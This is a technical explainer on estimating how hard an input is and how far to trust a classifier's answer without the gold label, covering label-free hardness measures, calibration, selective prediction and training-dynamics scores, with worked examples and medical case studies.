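# Estimating how hard an input is, and how far to trust a model's answer, without the correct label

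## What a difficulty score measures and what it needs to know

Difficulty estimation predicts how likely a model is to get a single input wrong. Confidence estimation measures how far to trust one particular answer. Engineers use both to decide which cases a system should answer alone and which it should pass to a person or a stronger model. The usual summary of a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into fixed classes) is its average accuracy on a test set, which gives every case the same number. For this reason, Lorena, Paiva and Prudencio (2024) argue in *Trusting My Predictions* for looking at single instances, and they survey the measures of hardness that researchers have proposed.

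When a hospital runs a classifier on a new chest X-ray, its engineers can read off the probability of each diagnosis, inspect the network's internal activations, find similar images in the training set, and run older saved copies of the model on the same image. They cannot check whether the diagnosis is right or compute the loss (the penalty that training minimises) on this image, because both require the gold label, the answer that evaluators take as correct. A doctor may supply that label next week or never. Many published methods cannot be used without it. *A Meta-heuristic Approach to Estimate and Explain Classifier Uncertainty* (Houston and Cosma, 2023) points out that most of the hardness measures Smith and Martinez introduced in 2011 rely on the instance's class, and so are of little use after deployment.

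### Difficulty, confidence and correctness

The gold label determines whether an answer is correct, while difficulty is a property of the instance (one input, with or without its gold label) and only makes sense relative to a task and a solver. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) gives the divisions 6/3 and 1252/626 as an example. A solver that notices that 1252 is twice 626 needs only one step, even though the larger numbers look harder. If such shortcuts count, difficulty depends on the algorithm as well as the task.

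*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how hard an input is for a single classifier h by the chance that h's answer is right given the input, Pr(h(X) = Y | X = x). The lower the chance, the harder the input. If the input fully determines its label, a fixed classifier is either right or wrong on it, so the chance is 1 or 0. Values in between come from real ambiguity, or from averaging over similar inputs, several models, or several sampled answers. Such averages can mislead. For example, a common practice is to label a maths problem hard for a language model when none of k sampled solutions is correct, but *Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026) finds that the model can solve some of these problems.

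A model can also get an easy input wrong. Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova (2025), in *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, scored the difficulty of 10,000 test images in three ways: by the labels of neighbouring images, by how early the network's layers settled on its final answer, and by disagreement among about 50 human annotators per image. The network misclassified some images that were easy by all three measures. For example, it classified a truck without a cabin as a ship, and its early layers already favoured that answer. Most label-free scores fail to detect such confident errors, which are wrong answers that the model gives consistently and with high probability.

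Uncertainty describes the whole predicted distribution for an input, while confidence describes one answer. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) writes uncertainty as U(x) and confidence as C(x, y), since confidence also depends on the answer y. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", where uncertainty concerns the spread over Paris, Lyon, Toulouse and so on, and confidence is the probability of Paris. Two inputs with predicted probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 have the same confidence in the top answer, but the second has higher entropy, a standard measure of spread. Many papers still treat the two words as opposites, which does little harm as long as they define the score clearly.

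### Three ways to depend on a test set

A score is test-set-dependent when nobody can compute it, or act on it, for one new instance alone. This happens in three ways.

- The score uses the instance's own gold label. The loss is the plainest case.
- The score, or the threshold that turns it into a verdict, uses the other test items. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026) expresses difficulty as a percentile within a reference set of exam questions, so a question has no value until it has a set to sit in. A rule such as "call the top third hard" has the same dependence. *Dataset Cartography* (2020) selects the most ambiguous 50%, 33% or 25% of a training set, which is harmless there because the whole set is at hand.
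- The score uses other models' answers to the same item. Item response theory, which fits item difficulty and model ability together, is the standard example, and *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes it as a common foundation for evaluation that takes difficulty into account.

A difficulty score can depend on several things at once, such as the label, other models and other test items. *Filtering instances and rejecting predictions to obtain reliable models in healthcare* (2025) defines instance hardness for a labelled instance with respect to a set of algorithms, so computing it requires both the label and the other models. Dependence on other test items is the easiest to remove, because engineers can set the cut-off beforehand on a separate labelled sample.

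Many methods that work without the new instance's label still used labels earlier, so they are label-free only at prediction time. Houston and Cosma's neighbour measure is one example. An older measure counts how many nearby training examples disagree with the instance's class, while theirs measures how mixed the neighbours' classes are, so only the neighbours need labels. Other methods use no labels at all for the task, such as comparing several answers that a language model gives to one question. A method built on labelled data depends on the population those labels came from. A method with no labels avoids that, but unlabelled inputs alone are not enough to determine how often a classifier errs.

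### What is left when the label is removed

Suppose the quantity of interest is a labelled score s(x, y), such as the loss, and only x is available. Write Y for the unknown label, distributed as it is among inputs like x. For any label-free guess g(x), the expected squared error splits exactly in two:

E[(s(x,Y) − g(x))² | x] = Var(s(x,Y) | x) + (E[s(x,Y) | x] − g(x))²

The cross term vanishes because s(x,Y) deviates from its mean by zero on average. The guess appears only in the last term, so the best guess is the mean, E[s(x,Y) | x], which is the average of the possible labels' scores, weighted by each label's probability. No estimator can remove the remaining error, Var(s(x,Y) | x), without the label or further information about the case.

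*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) treats loss prediction as a regression of this kind. Suppose the X-ray classifier gives pneumonia a probability of 0.8, and the score is the squared loss. The loss is 0.04 if the patient has pneumonia and 0.64 if not. If 80% of such patients have it, the best guess of the loss is 0.16, and the variance around that guess is about 0.058. The formula p(1 − p), which Gollakota and colleagues call the self-entropy predictor, gives the same guess using only the classifier's probability p. If only half of such patients have pneumonia, the true mean loss is 0.34, but the formula still gives 0.16.

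Of that 0.34, 0.25 would remain even with a perfect forecast of 0.5, and the other 0.09 comes from forecasting 0.8 instead. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, tie the irreducible part to aleatoric uncertainty (chance in the data) and the avoidable part to epistemic uncertainty (gaps in what the model has learned).

Gollakota and colleagues prove that a separate model trained on labelled data can do better than p(1 − p) only where the classifier's probabilities are off in some identifiable region of inputs. They tested this on credit-default and bank-marketing data. Well-calibrated classifiers, such as logistic regression and random forests, left almost no room for improvement, while naive Bayes and support vector machines left more. The result also depends on whether the second model receives only the classifier's output, or also the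 input, the classifier's internal representations, or outside facts such as a doctor's notes. Of these, only the outside facts can't be computed from the original input.

Averaging a difficulty score over the possible labels captures how ambiguous an input is, but not how surprising its true label is. One such score is surprisal, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the label's probability, in bits. An input with two equally likely labels scores 1 bit whichever label is correct. An input whose labels have probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 scores 0.01 bits if the likely label is correct and 6.6 bits if the other is. Its probability-weighted average is 0.08 bits, so a label-free score ranks it as far easier than the first input, even when the unlikely label is correct.

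Mislabelled data show most clearly why a difficulty score may need the label. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) defines mislabelling as a change in the label that leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, so a score that sees only the input x cannot detect it. Such a score can also miss difficulty in correctly labelled inputs. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) describes images that look like members of a different class and that, without their labels, are classified clearly but nearly always wrongly.

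Deciding when to abstain is a narrower task that requires only the expected loss given the input x. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves this for three versions of the problem, which set a fixed penalty for abstaining, a maximum error rate, or a minimum number of cases the model must answer. In all three, the best rule is to answer when the expected loss is below a threshold and abstain when it is above. Any score that ranks inputs in the same order as expected loss also works, even if its values mean nothing by themselves.

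### The highest softmax probability

The simplest confidence score is the largest class probability in the classifier's own output. A neural network classifier computes one raw number z_k for each class k, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). If the probabilities were exactly right, one minus the score would be the chance of error. That chance is the mean from the last section, with right-or-wrong as the labelled score.

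*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) established the probability a model gives its top answer as the standard score for later methods to be compared against. On three image datasets, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one 97%, 93% and 87% of the time, with the lowest figure on the hardest dataset. Taken at face value, though, the probabilities were poor guides to whether an answer was right. Wrong answers on handwritten digits had an average probability of 86%, and random noise got 91%.

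Much the same pattern appeared ten years later. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 decision models, which return a choice and a probability for each option, on 1,273 exam questions. It used the probability of the chosen option as the confidence score. Among answers scored at 0.90 or above, JEV got 15 of 877 wrong (1.7%), and Solar Decide Flash got 96 of 752 wrong (12.8%). Kev 4B, the least accurate model overall, got only 3% wrong, but just 199 of its answers scored that high. A cut-off of 0.90 is therefore little guide to a model's error rate until someone has measured that particular model against labels.

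### How to judge a score

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The usual summary, expected calibration error, groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size. Calibration alone is a weak requirement. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that always gives 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. Its score can't separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. They also checked the public reports for nine recent model releases and found that none reported calibration.

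AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking as the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one. Ties count half, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. (Hendrycks and Gimpel's percentages above are AUROC values.) A model's scores can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated. One model in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.811 with a calibration error of 0.331. Rabanser and Papernot show that recalibration cannot improve abstention if it keeps the order of the scores, because the same answers are accepted at any given coverage.

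Spearman correlation suits targets that come in degrees, such as the share of models that fail an item. It ranks the items by difficulty score and by target, then correlates the two sets of ranks. The correlation is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

Selective prediction means answering only when the score passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of items answered, and selective risk is the error rate among those items. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. Here are five invented items, ordered from most to least confident. The last two columns give the result of answering each item and everything above it.

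| Item | Confidence | Correct? | Other models that fail it (of 10) | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | yes | 1 | 20% | 0% |
| B | 0.92 | no | 4 | 40% | 50% |
| C | 0.80 | yes | 2 | 60% | 33% |
| D | 0.65 | yes | 5 | 80% | 25% |
| E | 0.55 | no | 8 | 100% | 40% |

A threshold of 0.60 drops item E and cuts the risk from 40% to 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.90 doubles the risk to 50%, because B is wrong but has high confidence. A perfect ranking would put A, C and D first and make no errors up to 60% coverage. There are six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, and the correct answer has the higher confidence in four of them, so AUROC is 0.67. Mean confidence is 0.78, but accuracy is 0.60. Multiplying every confidence by 0.77 would lower the mean to 0.60 without changing the order, so the risk-coverage curve would stay the same.

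The same score agrees much more closely with the other models' failures. Ranking the items from most to least confident gives the same order as ranking them from fewest to most failures, except that B and C are swapped, and the Spearman correlation is 0.9. The score tracks what is hard for models in general better than it tracks this model's own mistakes. If a paper reports only one of the two numbers, readers can badly misjudge the score.

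Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this area gives too much weight to confident errors and that AUROC ignores the classifier's overall accuracy. They divide accepted errors by all items instead of by accepted items, so at 40% coverage B scores 20%, while its selective risk is 50%. On five of six datasets, this change substantially altered the ranking of the methods they compared.

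## Neighbourhood and tree measures adapted to inputs without labels

Smith, Martinez and Giraud-Carrier (2014) call an instance hard if many different kinds of classifier get it wrong. Their score, instance hardness, averages over a set L of learning algorithms, each trained on other examples from the same dataset:

IH(x, y) = 1 − (1/|L|) Σ_j p_j(y | x)

Here p_j(y | x) is the probability that the classifier built by algorithm j assigns to the correct label y. In a simpler version, p_j is 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong, so an instance that six of nine classifiers get wrong has a hardness of 0.67.

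The three researchers grouped 20 common algorithms by how often their predictions differed and took one from each of nine groups, because nine near-copies of one algorithm would only measure what is hard for that algorithm. They then scored more than 190,000 instances from 64 datasets. For 17.5% of the instances, at least half of the nine algorithms were wrong, and for 2.3%, all nine were wrong.

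Instance hardness shows which instances are hard but not why. Smith and colleagues therefore added a set of hardness measures that need less computation. Each is tied to one possible cause, such as neighbours from other classes or a class with few members. The measures of class overlap, which occurs when examples of different classes have similar features, correlated most strongly with instance hardness. Besides the instance's own label, these measures need only the training data and a simple model of it.

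### Taking the label out of the formulas

Ueda, Rivolli and Lorena (2024), in *An Instance Level Analysis of Classification Difficulty for Unlabeled Data*, rewrote five such measures so that they need only the new instance's features and a labelled training set. The best known is k-disagreeing neighbours (kDN), the share of an instance's k nearest training examples that have a different label:

kDN(x, y) = (number of the k nearest neighbours of x with a label other than y) / k

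Without y there is nothing for the neighbours to disagree with, so the label-free version takes the entropy of their labels:

kDN_adj(x) = − Σ_c p_c ln p_c

where p_c is the share of the k neighbours that belong to class c. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose an instance has ten neighbours, nine blue and one red. Its kDN is 0.1 if it is blue and 0.9 if it is red, but the entropy is 0.325 nats either way. The table gives the values for this and three other neighbourhoods.

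| Neighbours (blue–red) | kDN if the instance is blue | kDN if it is red | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9–1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.325 |
| 7–3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.611 |
| 5–5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 |

With two classes, the label-free score is highest when the neighbourhood is evenly split, although kDN, which uses the instance's label, is only 0.5 there. Compared with that case, a red instance among nine blue neighbours has a much higher kDN but a much lower label-free score.

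A missing label can cause the largest errors in estimating kDN when nearly all the neighbours agree. In the 5–5 case, kDN is 0.5 whichever label is correct, so the label isn't needed. In the 9–1 case, kDN is 0.1 for a blue instance and 0.9 for a red one. If 90% of such instances are blue, the average kDN is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. This average is the best label-free estimate by squared error, but it is 0.72 too low for a red instance. Entropy is on a different scale from kDN, but with two classes it ranks neighbourhoods in the same order as this average.

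Class likelihood difference (CLD) compares how well an instance's features fit each class. Its likelihoods p(x|c) come from a simple model that treats the features as independent within each class, and every class gets the same prior probability p(c). The labelled formula subtracts the best rival class from the correct one:

CLD(x, y) = [1 − (p(x|y)p(y) − max_{c≠y} p(x|c)p(c))] / 2

The label-free formula subtracts the second-best class from the best one:

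CLD_adj(x) = [1 − (largest p(x|c)p(c) − second-largest p(x|c)p(c))] / 2

If the products are 0.4 for blue and 0.1 for red, CLD is 0.35 for a blue instance and 0.65 for a red one, while CLD_adj is 0.35 for both. The adapted formula in effect replaces the gold label with the most likely class, so the two scores are equal when that class is correct. When it is wrong, the label-free score is too low, and the gap grows the more strongly the model favours the wrong class.

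Tree depth needs the smallest change. A decision tree puts an instance through a series of tests on its features until it reaches a leaf, which determines the class. An instance that needs many tests counts as hard:

TD(x, y) = (depth of the leaf that x reaches) / (greatest depth that any training instance reaches)

The right-hand side does not contain y. The label affects the original measure only because the instance is one of the examples used to grow the tree. TD_adj(x) is the same ratio in a tree grown without that instance.

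Ueda and colleagues adapted two more measures in similar ways. The first uses the examples that share the instance's leaf in a decision tree. Its labelled form is the share of those examples whose label differs from the instance's, and its label-free form is the entropy of their labels. The second uses distances. Its labelled form compares the distance to the nearest example of the instance's own class with the distance to the nearest example of any other class. Its label-free form takes the nearest example of any class and divides its distance by the distance to the nearest example from a different class. If the nearest blue example is 1 unit away and the nearest red one is 4, the ratio is 0.25. A ratio near 1 means that two classes are about equally close.

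Some causes of hardness have no such substitute. Smith and colleagues found that instances outside their dataset's largest class had an average hardness of 0.41, compared with 0.16 for those inside it. Their measure of this effect uses nothing about an instance except its class, so without the label it has to rely on a guess at the class.

### Predicting the labelled score with a regressor

Ueda and colleagues' other approach computes the ordinary labelled measures, such as kDN, only for the training examples. A random forest regressor, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, is then trained to predict an example's score from its features, so it can estimate the score of a new instance without a label. Each hardness measure requires its own regressor.

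A regressor trained to minimise squared error has the advantage, in principle, of directly approximating the best label-free guess, E[s(x,Y) | x]. It also works for any labelled score, including those with no obvious label-free formula, such as records of how a model learned each example during training. In practice, it has to learn that average from a limited number of examples, each showing the score for only one label.

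### How well the two approaches recover the labelled scores

Ueda and colleagues compared the two approaches on five datasets. One was synthetic, with three overlapping clusters in two dimensions. The other four were medical and covered diabetes in women of Pima heritage, heart disease, and severe COVID-19 at two large hospitals in the São Paulo area. The COVID-19 records combined blood tests with age and sex, and a case counted as severe if the patient stayed at least 14 days or died.

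The team removed one instance at a time, treated it as unlabelled, and used all the others as the labelled training set. They set k to 10 for the neighbour measure and left the random forests at their default settings. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between each label-free score and the original score that uses the label.

Tree depth had the highest correlations under both approaches, and its regressors also had some of the lowest squared errors. Removing one instance from the training set barely changes the tree, so the instance usually reaches a leaf of similar depth. Pruning cuts back branches that fit only a few examples, which weakens the effect of the label further. An odd or mislabelled example can create its own branch in a full tree, but pruning tends to remove it.

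The correlations for kDN, CLD and the leaf measure were lower, especially on the two hospital datasets, where many patients had features typical of one class and a label from the other. On the synthetic data, label-free kDN rises with labelled kDN to a peak near the middle of the scale and then falls. With two classes, this curve follows from the formulas. If a share q of the neighbours disagrees with the instance, the entropy is −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), which is the same for q and 1 − q. Harder instances therefore have more mixed neighbourhoods only up to q = 0.5. Beyond that, a higher kDN means that more of the neighbours belong to the other class, so the entropy falls.

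A few instances on the falling side of the curve can lower the correlation a lot. For example, five invented instances with kDN values of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 have entropies of 0, 0.325, 0.500, 0.611 and 0.325. The Spearman correlation is 0.56, but it would be 1 without the last instance. A moderate correlation can therefore come from a score that ranks most instances correctly and the rest badly wrong. In practice, this is worse than the same correlation from small errors spread evenly, because the score fails where the evidence points clearly to the wrong class.

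On the four health datasets, the adapted formulas had higher correlations than the regressors for every measure except the leaf measure on the diabetes data. On the synthetic data, the regressors did better for most measures. Ueda and colleagues note that the hard synthetic instances lie along the borders between clusters, while the health data contain other kinds of difficulty, such as wrong labels.

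Wrong labels probably hurt the regressors more, though the experiment did not isolate this. If one patient in a group of similar patients has the wrong label, that patient's kDN is close to 1 and the others' are close to 0.1, so the regressor must learn very different targets for almost identical inputs. By default, each tree in the forest keeps splitting until it fits nearly all its training examples, and a tree that gives the mislabelled patient a separate leaf will predict a kDN near 1 for any new patient who falls in that leaf. In the entropy formula, the same wrong label is only one vote in ten. The synthetic clusters have two features and change smoothly from easy to hard, which suits a regressor much better.

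### Hard for whom?

A score that correlates highly with a labelled hardness measure may still predict errors poorly. Tree depth's ranking of instances changes least when the label is removed, largely because the original measure hardly used the label. But in Smith and colleagues' much larger study, tree depth was a weaker guide than kDN or CLD to which instances classifiers got wrong. Ueda and colleagues did not test whether any of the adapted scores predicts a classifier's mistakes, and left their use for abstention to later work.

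Smith and colleagues had already found a similar limit when they compared instance hardness with two scores from active learning, the field that studies which unlabelled examples are most worth labelling. The scores were the gap between the two most likely classes and the disagreement among a small committee of classifiers. Both picked out instances near the border between classes, but neither marked outliers as hard. Outliers here are instances that lie well inside another class's region, and classifiers tend to agree on the wrong answer for them.

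Even when computed with labels, kDN reflects some classifiers' difficulties better than others'. *Dynamic Ensemble Selection VS K-NN* (2018) compared a nearest-neighbour classifier with dynamic selection methods on 30 datasets. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an instance the most common label among its neighbours, while dynamic selection chooses which classifiers from a pool to use for each new instance. On instances where 70% of the neighbours had a different label, the nearest-neighbour classifier was right about 5% of the time, while the best selection methods were right more than half the time. The nearest-neighbour result is close to true by definition, since the classifier follows the majority and most of the neighbours had a different label. But the dynamic selection result shows that many of these instances were not hard for every model.

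A label-free score can help decide whether to use the nearest neighbours' answer or dynamic selection. DESlib, a software library for dynamic selection, has an *Instance Hardness* module with a function that measures class overlap around a test instance without using its label. If there is little overlap, the library can use the nearest neighbours' answer, and otherwise it uses dynamic selection. However, if seven neighbours belong to one class and three to another, the score is the same whether the majority is right or wrong, so the library treats both cases the same way. An outlier whose ten neighbours all belong to the wrong class never triggers dynamic selection, because the score finds no overlap.

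The result also depends on what counts as a neighbour. Smith and colleagues used straight-line distance between feature values. For images, Meng and colleagues calculated kDN on raw pixels, to measure difficulty in the data, and on the network's internal representations at several layers. Two images can be close in one of these spaces and far apart in another, so an image's nearest neighbours can all share a label when chosen by pixels but have mixed labels when chosen by a late layer's representations.

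The entropy score can also be misleading for an input unlike anything in the training set. Such an input still has ten nearest neighbours, however far away they are, and if all ten share a class, the entropy is zero. The distance ratio is more reliable here. An input's distances to any two training examples differ by at most the distance between those examples, so the ratio approaches 1 as the input moves away. An engineer who uses the entropy score should therefore also check the distance to the neighbours, which needs no label either.

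### Filtering with labels, rejecting without them

Hospitals could use hardness measures that require the correct label to clean their training data, even though they cannot compute these measures for a new patient. *Filtering instances and rejecting predictions to obtain reliable models in healthcare* tests this approach on Brazilian records, with a different measure for new patients. Valeriano and colleagues used seven algorithms to calculate the instance hardness of each training case, removed a share of the hardest cases from each class, and trained a classifier built from many small decision trees on the rest. For new patients, they calibrated the classifier's probabilities and rejected any case whose highest class probability was below a threshold.

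They chose how much to filter and where to set the threshold by minimising a cost on held-out data:

Cost = 4(1 − F) + R + (1 − C)

F is the macro-F1 score, which averages a measure of accuracy over the classes. R is the share of cases rejected, and C is the classifier's mean confidence. The last term rewards high confidence whether or not it is justified.

In the largest of the three case studies, the classifier predicted which dengue patients would need a hospital bed. It was trained on 29,920 cases from 2023 and run on 14,345 from early 2024. The procedure removed the hardest 10% of training cases and set the threshold at 0.94. The lower threshold in the table, 0.82, came from another arm of the experiment. The coverage and error rates follow from the acceptance and recall figures published for each class.

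| Training data | Threshold | Cases answered | Error rate among them | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | none | 100% | 22.9% | 0.867 |
| Hardest 10% removed | none | 100% | 23.4% | 0.955 |
| Hardest 10% removed | 0.94 | 84% | 19.6% | 0.988 |
| All | 0.82 | 75% | 17.5% | 0.927 |
| All | 0.94 | 38% | 12.5% | 0.955 |

Valeriano and colleagues prefer combining filtering with rejection, because it answers far more cases than rejection alone at the same threshold of 0.94. But that threshold is less strict for the filtered classifier. Filtering raised the mean confidence by almost 0.09 without lowering the error rate, so many more cases passed. A fair comparison uses the same coverage for both classifiers. Linear interpolation between the unfiltered classifier's results at 75% and 100% coverage gives an error rate of about 19.4% at 84% coverage, slightly below the 19.6% with filtering.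 The true relationship may not be linear, but these figures provide no evidence that filtering helped the classifier rank its answers.

Filtering also made the classifier overconfident in the second case study, where it decided whether to authorise a patient's visit to a specialist. After the procedure removed 35% of the training cases, the classifier's mean confidence on 2,151 test requests was 0.949, but only about 70% of its decisions were right. With a confidence threshold of 0.82, it answered 92% of the requests and got about 29% of those wrong. Without filtering, it answered only 31% of the requests at the same threshold and got about 13% of those wrong. Brazil's public health system is testing the model in a closely monitored beta.

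Filtering probably inflates confidence because it leaves the training data with fewer hard cases than the hospital will see in new patients. The removed cases include people whose outcome was the opposite of what their features suggested. The hospital will keep seeing such patients and can't filter them out, because they look like easy cases until the outcome is known. If the calibration step also learns from the filtered data, it will fit the classifier's probabilities to an error rate that doesn't hold for new patients. Engineers who filter their training data this way should set the threshold and check calibration on an unfiltered sample.

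The third case study used COVID-19 records from the same public repository as Ueda and colleagues' hospital data. The classifier learned from 1,432 patients at one São Paulo hospital and predicted severe illness for 185 patients at another. Without filtering, a confidence threshold of 0.88 rejected all 185. With filtering, 87% of patients passed the same threshold. The classifier was wrong about roughly a quarter of them, with a mean confidence of 0.966.

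Valeriano and colleagues also tried a more elaborate rejection score, the uncertainty estimated from a group of classifiers, but it did not solve the problem. On the dengue data, the cost function led to no rejections. On the specialist requests, the group's answers were far more accurate, but more than 90% of requests were rejected. The study did not test neighbourhood entropy or the other adapted measures as rejection scores, so it is unclear whether they would add anything to the classifier's own probability.

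## The area under the loss curve and related training records

A network in training passes over the same examples many times, and each pass is called an epoch. The loss on some examples is low after one or two epochs, while on others it stays high for most of training. Several difficulty scores condense this record, known as training dynamics, into a single number. The simplest adds up the losses. Arriaga and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Unsupervised Difficulty Estimation with Action Scores*, call the sum the action score:

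A(x, y) = Σ_n L(y, m(x; θ_n))

Here m(x; θ_n) is the model's output for x with its parameters at epoch n, and L is the loss. On a plot of loss against epochs, A is the area under the instance's curve. For a classifier, L is usually the cross-entropy, −ln p_n(y | x), where p_n(y | x) is the probability the model gives the gold label y at epoch n. A is then minus the logarithm of the product of these probabilities over all epochs. A longer paper, *Difficulty Estimation with Action Scores for Computer Vision Tasks* (Arriaga, Palacio and Valdenegro-Toro), justifies the sum by defining difficulty as the total effort of learning an instance, where effort is loss multiplied by time.

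Both papers call the method unsupervised, although its formula contains the label y. The term fits in that nobody has to supply difficulty ratings or change the model. The training loop already computes the losses, and the method only stores and adds them. The term also fits tasks whose loss involves no label, such as reconstructing an input from a compressed version of it. But a classifier's loss can't be computed without the correct label. Arriaga and Valdenegro-Toro scored the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network never trained on those images, but the formula used their labels.

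The hardest images can look easy when the correct label isn't used. Arriaga and colleagues took the five test images with the highest action scores and found each one's eight nearest neighbours in the network's last layer of features. Each image's neighbours all came from a single wrong class. A cat lying flat had only ships around it, and a frog had only airplanes. Neighbourhood entropy would therefore rate all five images as easy, but their loss rose during training because the network gave the correct label less and less probability.

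### Confidence, variability, margins and forgetting

Three older methods summarise much the same record in other ways. They were designed to clean, map or shrink labelled training sets, so using the gold label was not a drawback.

*Dataset Cartography* averages the gold label's probability over E epochs and also measures how much it varies:

confidence: μ(x, y) = (1/E) Σ_e p_e(y | x)

variability: σ(x, y) = √[(1/E) Σ_e (p_e(y | x) − μ)²]

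Instances with high confidence and low variability are easy to learn, those with low confidence and low variability are hard to learn, and those with high variability are ambiguous. "Confidence" here means confidence in the gold label, which can differ from the model's answer. In an experiment on WinoGrande, a fill-in-the-blank task with two options, researchers flipped the labels of 1% of the training examples, all of them easy to learn, and retrained the model. The flipped examples moved towards low confidence, although their sentences had not changed. A simple classifier that used only the confidence score then separated flipped from clean examples perfectly on a balanced test set. With only variability, it reached an F1 score of 70%.

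The area under the margin uses the raw class scores z instead of the softmax probabilities. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, define the margin at epoch t as the assigned label's lead over its best rival, and average it over T epochs:

M_t(x, y) = z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i

AUM(x, y) = (1/T) Σ_t M_t(x, y)

Suppose a photograph of a bird is labelled "dog". Training on that photograph raises its dog score, but training on all the correctly labelled birds raises its bird score. The bird score is higher for most of training, so the average margin is strongly negative.

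How negative an example's area under the margin (AUM) must be to indicate a wrong label depends on the dataset. When Pleiss and colleagues gave 40% of the CIFAR-100 training images random labels, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had a negative AUM. They therefore moved a random share of the training examples into an invented extra class, where every label is wrong, and used the 99th percentile of those examples' AUM values as the cut-off. On CIFAR-10 with the same share of random labels, removing the images below the cut-off reduced test error from 43.3% to 12.5%. Removing exactly the mislabelled images would have reduced it to 9.7%.

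Counting how often a network forgets an example requires recording only whether each of its answers during training was right or wrong. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) defines a forgetting event as the network classifying an example correctly at one presentation and wrongly at the next. It treats an example that the network never gets right as forgotten infinitely often. The network learned and never forgot about 31% of CIFAR-10's training images in any of five runs, compared with 92% for handwritten digits. When the researchers randomly changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels, the network forgot every mislabelled image at least once or never learned it.

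### One curve and two possible areas

Suppose a two-class classifier gives its final predicted class probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 over three epochs. If that class is correct, the area is 0.693 + 0.357 + 0.105 = 1.16 nats. If it is wrong, the gold label's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the area is 0.693 + 1.204 + 2.303 = 4.20 nats. The table gives all five scores for this instance, counting the tie in the first epoch as a wrong answer.

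| Score | Predicted class is correct | Predicted class is wrong | Predicted label used instead of gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss area (nats) | 1.16 | 4.20 | 1.16 |
| Mean confidence | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Variability | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Area under the margin | 1.01 | −1.01 | 1.01 |
| Forgetting events | 0 | never learned | 0 |

The last column shows the scores an engineer can compute without the gold label. They always equal the scores in the column for a correct answer, so a confident error looks easy by every score in the table.

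Of the five, only variability is the same for either label in a two-class task. When one class's probability rises by 0.2, the other's falls by 0.2, so both vary equally. An engineer can therefore find the ambiguous instances in a two-class task without labels. But easy and hard-to-learn instances both have low variability, and telling them apart requires the label. With three or more classes, variability also depends on the label.

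With two classes, the gap between the two areas is the sum of the margins, which here is 0 + 0.847 + 2.197 = 3.04 nats. The more strongly the model favoured a wrong answer during training, the further the predicted label's area falls below the true label's area.

The best label-free estimate is again a probability-weighted average, this time of the two areas. If 90% of such predictions are right, the estimate is 0.9 × 1.16 + 0.1 × 4.20 = 1.46 nats. If only 60% are right, it is 2.37 nats. The saved probabilities are enough to compute an area for every possible label, but the weights must come from labelled data.

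The loss curve helps in deciding when to abstain only if it improves the estimate of the chance of error. It contains information that the final probability lacks. When the loss is computed with the predicted label, an instance whose predicted class had a probability of 0.9 at all three epochs has an area of 0.32, compared with 1.16 for the one that climbed from 0.5 to 0.9. If answers that the network reached slowly are wrong more often than equally confident answers that it reached early, the area is useful without the gold label. Scores based on disagreement between checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, test this idea more directly.

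### An instance that was never in training

An X-ray that arrives after deployment has no loss curve, even if a doctor labels it immediately, because it wasn't available during training. Engineers can rebuild the curve only if they saved checkpoints during training and run them on the new image. Running ten checkpoints takes ten times the computation of one prediction. Arriaga and Valdenegro-Toro avoided this problem because they already had the test images and could score them after every epoch.

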